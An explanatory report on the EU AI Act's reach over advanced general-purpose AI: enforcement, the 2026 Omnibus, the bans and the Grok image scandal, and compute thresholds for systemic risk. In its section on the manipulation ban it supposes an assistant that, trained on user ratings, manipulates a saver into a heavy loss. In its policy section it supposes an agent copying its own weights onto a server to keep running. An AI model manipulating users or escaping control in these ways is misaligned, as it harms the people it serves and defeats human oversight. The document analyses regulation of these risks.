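# Whether the EU AI Act can constrain advanced general-purpose AI and be adopted elsewhere

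## What the Act regulates and who enforces it

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union regulation from June 2024 that sets common rules for AI in all 27 member states. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for AI in sensitive fields such as hiring and medical devices, and regulates the general-purpose models that products like ChatGPT run on. It is the first law to put binding duties on the developers of the most capable of these models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. People still disagree about whether the Act changes what the developers of the most advanced AI do, and about how far companies and governments outside Europe will adopt similar rules. This kind of spread is called the "Brussels effect", a name that comes from the spread of earlier EU laws.

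### A product-safety law

The EU regulates toys, lifts and machinery by a common method. Manufacturers can design and test more or less what they like, but a product must meet certain requirements when it first goes on sale, and public authorities can later inspect it, order changes or withdraw it from the market. The AI Act applies this method to software. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, is full of terms from product regulation, such as importers, distributors, CE marks, recalls and market surveillance authorities.

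Most duties begin when a system or model is placed on the market, which Article 3 defines as first making it available in the EU. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment, so a free chatbot counts. Access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model, also counts. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, lists APIs beside software libraries, downloads and physical copies, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* adds cloud services and integration into apps. A provider (the company that develops the model or system and supplies it under its own name) has the same duties when it supplies a model in the EU wherever it is based, whether in California or Paris.

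The Act also covers AI systems that are "put into service", meaning supplied directly to a customer for first use or used by the provider itself inside the EU. This definition applies only to systems, so a model on its own is covered only if it is placed on the market. That makes a model its developer uses only in-house a difficult case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) closes part of this gap by treating a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a product that it places on the market.

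The Act mostly does not apply before AI is placed on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development up to that point, except testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts AI solely for scientific research, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does not require a licence to train a model of any size. A developer may hold a very capable model for months before selling anything, and this gap in coverage is probably the main structural reason to doubt that a product-safety law can govern frontier development.

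### One model, one chatbot

A model is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers, that turns an input into an output. A system is a usable product, and *Classify whether your software is regulated*, a guide by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that a model is the essential component but needs other parts, such as an interface, to become a system. The Act's rules for models cover only "general-purpose" ones. The European Commission, citing Article 3(63), defines these as models that show significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products.

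Suppose that an American company trains one language model, builds one chatbot on it and offers both in Europe.

When the company first sells API access to the model, it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. It must then document the model, pass information to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act's top tier covers models with systemic risk, which it identifies mainly by the amount of computation used in training. If the model is in this tier, Article 55 also requires the company to evaluate it, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful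 manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

The chatbot is a system, and other parts of the Act govern it. Article 5 bans certain practices for every system, including harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and unfair social scoring. Under the transparency duties in Article 50, the chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and its output must carry machine-readable marks. The longest part of the Act, on high-risk systems, applies only if the chatbot has one of the listed uses or is a safety component in a regulated product. An all-purpose assistant would not normally be covered. If the company sells the same chatbot as a tool for ranking job applicants, it must meet requirements that include risk management, data-quality controls, logging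 and human oversight, even though the underlying model is unchanged.

If a European bank uses the API to build its own customer assistant, the bank is the provider of that new system and is responsible for it. The American company remains the provider of the model.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not cover general-purpose systems, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The rules for a general-purpose system depend, as for any other system, on whether it is prohibited, high-risk or neither.

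The line between model and system is less clear than the example suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that legal definitions of "AI model" are sparse and often derivative, which causes practical problems when a law gives model providers and system providers different duties. It counts the EU Act among such laws, and the Act defines a general-purpose model without first defining a model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, changes the model, while a filter that screens requests before they reach the model is separate from it, and a developer may well use both. A 2026 amendment to the Act lists refusal training and runtime filters together as safeguards of a "system".

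### Who enforces which part

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises all providers of general-purpose models. According to the Commission, the office also handles AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities handle the rest, except that the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The American company would therefore deal with the AI Office for both its model and its chatbot, while the bank would deal with a national regulator.

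Even where one company made both the model and the system, national authorities remain responsible for systems in critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and most regulated products, and for some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The Commission has said that enforcement will depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

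The maximum fines differ by layer. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, they are €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by model providers. For a large company, the percentage sets the maximum. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €1.4 billion for running a banned system, but no more than €600 million for neglecting its duties on loss of control. The AI Office can also demand information, evaluate a model and require its withdrawal. Still, the lower maximum for model providers is a little odd if one thinks that the gravest risks come from the most capable models.

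### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. The table gives the dates as they stand after the 2026 amendment.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties; transparency duties for systems |
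| 2 December 2026 | New bans on sexual imagery made without consent and on child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

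The model duties were binding for a year before anyone could penalise a breach. Under Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the chapter on models applied from August 2025, but Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine model providers, did not. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

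The European Commission (2025) confirmed in an FAQ that the bans cover every system, whatever its release date. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for models. This extra time probably matters little for the most advanced models, because developers replace them within months.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The 2026 amendment is usually called the AI Omnibus. According to Digital Policy Alert's legislative tracker, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and the political deal came on 7 May 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

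Its most urgent purpose was to postpone those rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted text, delays the requirements for listed high-risk uses by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. The stated reasons are that the technical standards, which tell a company how to meet the requirements, were late, and so were the national authorities that were to check compliance. The delay also enlarges a loophole, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the new date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. A single unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

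Until the end of 2027, this removes the rules that would have governed a very capable AI system used in hiring, lending or education. The bans, the transparency duties and the model duties remain.

The Omnibus also added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate imagery of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider breaks them if such output is the system's purpose, or if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The second test can apply to an all-purpose image generator that nobody designed for abuse.

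The Code of Practice is a voluntary code from 2025 that providers can use to show that they meet the model duties. Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity throughout the EU. This was the closest the Act came to letting a voluntary code apply to companies that had refused to sign it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in the version that went to the Council of member-state governments for its final vote, also removes this power. According to its explanatory note, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity. (Authorities do presume that a company complies if it follows an official technical standard.) The Commission still has to assess whether the Code covers the duties in the Act and publish the result, and providers can rely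 on a code that it finds adequate. But a company that doesn't sign the Code can try to show compliance by other means, and no longer risks the Commission extending the Code to everyone.

None of the Omnibus's 43 numbered amendments to the Act changes Articles 51 to 55, which determine which models carry systemic risk and what their providers must do. The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's jurisdiction over a developer's own systems to cases where the model and system come from different companies in the same corporate group. The charge that the EU gutted its AI law in 2026 therefore seems fair for high-risk systems, at least for now, but wrong for frontier models.

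### Where AGI would fit

The Act does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but it could still apply to it. The definition of a general-purpose model sets a minimum level of generality and no maximum, so it would cover an AGI-level model supplied in the EU, which would very likely belong to the systemic-risk tier. A product built on that model would be an AI system, a category that Article 3 defines to include machines with "varying levels of autonomy". A company that sold both would have both sets of duties. The present text has no further provisions for systems that reach human level, such as a separate licence, an extra tier or an automatic halt.

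Coverage on paper does not settle whether the Act constrains such a system. For any given rule, that depends on three questions.

Whether a rule applies to a system depends largely on what triggers the rule. A duty that begins when a model is placed on the market may not cover one that stays inside the company, and a ban on particular practices may not cover a system that is dangerous in some other way.

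**Does the rule demand more than the company would do anyway?** A duty to test for dangerous capabilities changes a good deal only at developers that do not already run such tests. The fairest comparison is with the same company's conduct before the rule applied, or in countries where it does not apply.

An investigation under the Act and the court case that follows can easily outlast the model's commercial life. For some harms, especially loss of control, a fine after the event would come too late, so a rule would help only if it worked before the model's release.

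## The banned practices and the Grok image scandal

Article 5 contains the Act's only outright bans, so it is the first place to look for a limit on what a very capable system may do. Eight of its ten entries date from 2024. Five ban harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, unfair social scoring, predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping. Modulos, a compliance company, lists the other three: emotion recognition in workplaces and education, biometric categorisation that infers traits such as race or religion, and real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

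Most of these bans concern surveillance and the sorting of people, and a police force could violate them with fairly simple software. A system that hacked a bank, helped someone design a pathogen or copied itself to a rented server would violate none of them. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act's general exemptions, including the one for national security, also apply to the bans. Of the original eight, the ban on manipulation is probably the easiest for a general-purpose assistant to violate without anyone having planned it.

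### The ban on manipulation

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to give answers that users rate highly, and the assistant becomes very good at changing people's minds along the way. Nobody at the company wanted this. A user with €40,000 in savings asks it about a risky investment fund, has a long and friendly conversation, invests all the money and loses half.

The ban, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, has four main elements, and a regulator must prove all of them. The Commission published guidelines in February 2025 on how it interprets them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

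**Technique.** The system must use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images hidden so that people do not consciously perceive them. The assistant writes ordinary text, so the subliminal part does not apply. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or other factors that make people easy to influence. The assistant may well do this, for example by repeatedly bringing up the user's fear of inflation.

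The difficulty is the word "purposefully". Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal commentary, reads the guidelines as requiring that the provider or the deployer (whoever uses the system) intends to cause significant harm, which would put the assistant outside the ban. That reading looks too narrow, because Recital 29 of the Act states that intent to cause significant harm is not necessary if the harm results from a manipulative practice. Even if intent to harm is not required, a regulator would still have to explain whose purpose the manipulation served. Deception might be easier to establish, because the regulator could point to a false statement if the assistant invented the fund's past returns. However, it is unclear whether an unplanned error counts as a deceptive "technique".

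**Material distortion of behaviour** is more favourable to the regulator, because either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour is enough. A company could measure the effect by giving one random group of users the persuasive assistant and another a neutral version, then comparing how many people in each group bought the fund. The ban covers distorting the behaviour of a group as well as of one person, so a clear difference between the groups would be good evidence. The company would hold most of the data, but the AI Office can request information and inspect premises when it supervises a system.

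**Impaired decision.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The experiment could show that the technique changed the group's decisions, though hardly that it changed any one investor's. Impairment is harder to show, because an assistant that changes minds with accurate and relevant reasons leaves people better informed, and the ban should not cover it. A regulator might test what the two groups understood about the fund's risks when they decided. If users of the persuasive version bought more and understood less, the case would be fairly strong.

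**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial, and the practice need only be reasonably likely to cause it. A loss of €20,000 would probably qualify. It is harder to say whether small harms to many people would. If the assistant talked a million users into phone contracts that cost €3 a month more than they needed, they would lose €36 million a year in total, but only €36 each. The text includes harm to a "group of persons", which may or may not allow a regulator to add these losses together.

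The assistant in the example would therefore probably escape the ban, mainly because of the first element. But if the developer ran the experiment itself, saw the result and kept the persuasive version because it sold better, a regulator could argue that the manipulation had become purposeful.

The separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not require a manipulative technique. It applies only when a system exploits a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so it might protect an investor who was deeply in debt but not an ordinary saver. Providers of the most capable models must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation, intended or not, as part of their systemic-risk duties.

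### Grok and the new bans

The two newest bans came out of a scandal involving Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter photos of real people with a short text prompt, and many used it to make those people appear undressed.

Estimates of the scale differ. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog. LexisNexis (2026) reports the watchdog's own estimate as about three million images of women and children in a matter of days. "Sexualised" covers more than nude or illegal images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual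 abuse images at 23,000 or more.

X first limited the tool to paying subscribers and then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. X's measures did not convince the Commission, which opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the main issues are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok into its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before doing so.

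Vergnolle's study of X's filings suggests the company has a weak case. X had produced three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. The investigation was still undecided in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

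The EU wrote a new ban and brought it into application in less time than that. The Commission's original AI Omnibus proposal, from November 2025, contained nothing on the subject. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the European Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026. The final law followed in July, and the bans applied from 2 December.

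This is fast for EU legislation, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. An amending law with a hard August deadline was already going through the institutions, so lawmakers didn't have to start a new one. The harm was visible, and much of the material was already criminal. Even so, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), who welcomed the ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, asked lawmakers to spare legitimate uses. A ban on something that AI companies consider commercially valuable, or that has not yet hurt anyone, would probably take longer.

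The new bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. An all-purpose image generator is tested for foreseeable output and missing safeguards, but only output that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification" counts. Under the European Union's explanatory notes to the amendment, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The notes also say the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so generating it by accident is not a breach.

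Had this rule applied in December 2025, Grok would very likely have failed the test, because ordinary users produced enormous numbers of the images with simple prompts and the safeguards did not work. The AI Office would have been responsible for the case, since Grok runs inside a very large platform. Under the amendment, however, the first step in assessing such a system is the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, and X's assessment left Grok out. The AI Office can still investigate and penalise breaches afterwards, but starting with the platform's assessment could delay it considerably.

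A company that breaks any of the bans faces the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the day the new bans started to apply, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, and published draft guidelines on the bans. It is taking comments on the draft until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply before they have the final version.

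The ban had little visible effect that morning. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation with Benjamin Shultz for the news site Indicator, found that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and Shultz also tested ten sites with a photorealistic image of a person who does not exist. None rejected the image because of its content, and six produced a nude picture for free.

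One day is too short to judge enforcement, and the test does not prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable real people and allows images made with their consent. The test does show that evidence is hard to get, because the sites mostly rely on users ticking a box to say they have consent, and an outsider cannot check what happens to a real photo without uploading one. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators need full access to how the sites process images, or a legal way to test them with photos donated by volunteers.

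Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban when it had not finished enforcing its existing law, the Digital Services Act. The Grok case gives this criticism some support. But the Digital Services Act regulates how platforms manage risk, while the new ban also applies to websites too small to count as very large platforms.

### Banning a use or a capability

A use ban prohibits something people do with AI. A capability ban prohibits having or releasing a system that can do a certain thing, even if nobody has yet made it do so. Self-replication is the standard example. A use ban would forbid running an AI agent that copies itself onto other computers without permission. A capability ban would forbid a company from releasing, or perhaps even training, a model that could copy its own weights to a new server, start itself there and keep running without human help.

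Nearly all the bans in Article 5, like most bans elsewhere, cover what people do with an AI system rather than what the system can do. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that prohibitions address uses nearly four times as often as capabilities, "so enforcement waits on harm". The EU's choice partly reflects its legal powers. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, traces most of the Act's bans to the EU's power to regulate its internal market. That power suits rules about selling products better than rules about what a laboratory may build.

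The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 open letter whose signatories include Nobel laureates and AI researchers, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026 and to back them with robust enforcement. It allowed for limits on capabilities as well as uses. The argument for limiting capabilities is that a penalty comes too late once a system has escaped human control, and there might be no human user who had broken a rule. Schwab and colleagues add that dangerous capabilities arise when a company trains a model and then pass to every system built on it, so a regulator looking at one application at a time may miss them.

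Critics reply that such lines are vague. Cloud services routinely copy software between servers, and an agent that installs a second AI model at a customer's request has done nothing alarming. A workable ban on self-replication would have to specify what counts as a copy, how much human help is allowed and how long the copy must survive. The manipulation ban already has this problem with the word "purposefully", but lawyers can reduce the vagueness with definitions and guidance.

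Testing is a more serious difficulty, because a model that fails to replicate itself in a laboratory might succeed with better tools or a better prompt. Self-replication also relies on ordinary skills that customers want from a software agent, such as writing code, renting a server and moving large files, so a strict ban could cover many useful products.

Contrary to another reply, the Act's systemic-risk duties don't already do what a red line would. They cover the right subjects, including loss of control, but they require a company to assess and reduce risks rather than stop at a fixed point, and the maximum fine for neglecting them is lower than for breaking a ban. The duties also depend on much the same capability tests as a red line would, so anyone who thinks those tests are too unreliable for a ban should also doubt the duties.

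Lawmakers could write a compromise rule on self-replication modelled on the image bans, which leave the capability legal but prohibit releasing a system when a specified harmful result is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Such a rule would allow useful software agents and put the burden on developers to show that their safeguards work. The Commission must keep Article 5 under review, which gives it a regular occasion to propose the rule, but Parliament and the Council would have to pass it. The rule would still apply only from release or first use, and a model that can copy itself might do so during testing.

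## Which models count as posing systemic risk

Unlike the Act's bans, its duties on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control apply only to providers of models in the top tier, those with systemic risk.

### How a model enters the top tier

There are two ways in, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as it stands after the AI Omnibus. A general-purpose model can have "high impact capabilities", or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 10^25 is ten million billion billion.)

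Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This definition is nearly circular, because it places a model in the top tier for being as capable as the models at the top and doesn't specify any task the model must be able to do. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts that the required level will change as capabilities increase. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

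A model that can give a novice real help with making a pathogen is just as dangerous two years later, even if its rivals have become far more capable. But its provider could then argue that it is no longer among the most advanced models. One reason for a moving standard, which the European Commission hinted at in 2024, is that society may adapt to more advanced models. Such adaptation seems plausible for phishing emails but much less so for pathogens.

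Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the word "specific". They see no reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. A small model built into many hospitals or banks could also do widespread damage. One reply is that the Act's high-risk rules cover such uses, but those rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

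### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The compute presumption makes this vague test usable. *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it was estimated. An error of up to 30% is acceptable.

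In exceptional cases, the provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and comply with the duties while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. This seems right, since a company could otherwise cite its safeguards to avoid the duties that require them. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the model no longer counts as posing systemic risk, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

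The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under *Annex XIII* of the Act, reproduced by Prighter, it must consider criteria including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

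### Counting the compute

For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

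6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is more than three times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a real model of about this size.

A company can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half of peak speed, it would reach 10^25 operations in just over 23 days.

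The cumulative compute total includes later training by the same provider, even after release, because the European Commission treats everything after the start of the main training run as part of one model's life. An update can therefore move a model into the systemic-risk tier. The total also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, including samples the provider discarded.

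Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^25. The developer then uses the model to generate 4 trillion tokens of training text, keeps the best trillion and trains the model on them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the generation adds 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the extra training adds 0.6 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, which puts the model in the top tier. If only the generation of the kept samples counted, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 and the model would remain below the threshold. Both totals differ from the threshold by much less than the 30% margin of error, so the classification of a model this close to it depends heavily on the developer's own estimate.

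The provider can leave out compute for safety tests, failed experiments and separate reward models that score the main model's answers. It can also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure can use a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original model counted as posing systemic risk, the new provider's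 version does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

The Commission admits that few modifications are currently this large. The test works well when a company adds major new abilities, but poorly when someone removes safeguards. Training the same model on 100 million tokens of harmful answers might stop it refusing dangerous requests, yet would take only 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that this training changed the systemic risk significantly. A company that adds tools or a search function without retraining has probably changed the system rather than the model.

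### ESM3, a biology model outside the rules

Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can count as posing systemic risk. This requirement is the main obstacle to regulating ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. This can help scientists design medicines and vaccines, but it could also help someone design a biological weapon, so ESM3 is a "dual-use" technology.

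Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They base this qualitative judgement on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and acknowledge that other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk. The case for regulating ESM3 is therefore plausible but unproven.

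Qureshi and colleagues' compute figure for ESM3 needs correcting. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which is free to download, has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. But multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The same formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, so the published figure almost certainly belongs to that version. Either way, ESM3 is far below 10^25 FLOP. The correction matters because the small open version, which concerns Qureshi and colleagues most, falls below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model starts. The largest version passes that part of the test.

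The text of the Act gives them some support. Recital 98 treats a model as general enough to qualify if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Recital 110 mentions biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development, and Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input or output. But the examples in Recital 99 are text, audio, images and video, and the Act does not specify whether a model that does many different tasks within one field has "significant generality".

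The Commission's guidelines are less favourable to covering ESM3. Besides the 10^23 figure, their test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also list models made specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems" as examples outside the rules. A model that fails the test can still be covered if it shows significant generality and can do a wide range of tasks, but ESM3 could qualify this way only if the Commission accepted that generality within biology is enough.

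Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The quickest is for the Commission to read the definition of a general-purpose model broadly and then designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk. The Commission would have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is hard to argue for a model that cannot hold a conversation or write software. Alternatively, the Commission could revise its guidelines, without anyone else's approval, to drop the language requirement or add a test for generality within a field. Either change would make ESM3 a general-purpose model but would not classify it as posing systemic risk.

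Their third proposal is to amend the Act so that models that are not general-purpose can also be designated. This would solve the problem most directly, but it would need a full legislative process. The fourth is to use other laws, such as export controls on dual-use goods or the proposed EU Biotech Act. Export controls would do little about misuse inside the EU, and none of the four proposals would recover copies of the open version that people have already downloaded.

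### How well compute tracks capability now

The threshold dates from when developers gained most new capabilities by training larger models on more text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reports that the link between this initial training and capability has since weakened.

Reinforcement learning causes the fewest problems in counting compute. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Under the Commission's general rule that all compute contributing to capabilities counts, the provider should probably include the attempts as well as the updates. However, the same amount of compute may improve coding or mathematics more when a developer uses it this way, so two models with the same total can have quite different abilities.

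The compute a model uses when it runs does not count. A model given an hour to work on a problem may solve it when a few seconds would not have been enough, even though its parameters and training compute are the same. Epoch AI usually estimates undisclosed training compute from test scores, but not for "reasoning" models, because their heavy compute during use may distort the relationship between scores and training compute.

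Distillation leaves a larger gap. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens for a student model with 20 billion parameters, generating them takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the student on 10 trillion tokens in total takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The student's total is about a fifth of the threshold, because the 3.6 × 10^25 used to train its teacher does not count. If the same company made both, the Commission might treat them as one model, since it defines a model's life broadly and mentions distillation when explaining why. A student made by a competitor would be outside the tier unless the Commission designated it.

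Running many copies of a model together as agents does not increase its training compute either. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act overlooks risks from interactions between agents and from several models failing in the same way. This probably matters little when all the agents run on one frontier model, because its provider already has the systemic-risk duties. The gap is more serious for large groups of smaller models, or for agents from several companies, where no single provider can test the combined behaviour.

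Designation could cover some of these cases, but the Commission has not made it a priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold as one of the year's priorities and systemic-risk criteria as one of the items to set aside.

### Whether to raise the threshold

In 2024 the European Commission wrote that a "handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models from a dozen developers at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 models that might be. The list is global and ends in mid-2025, so the number is certainly higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

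The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers the Act gives it. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France asked for an update in January 2025. By that summer, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany both wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission still had not committed to one in April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would exceed the threshold within months. The official text of 27 July 2026 still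 sets it at 10^25.

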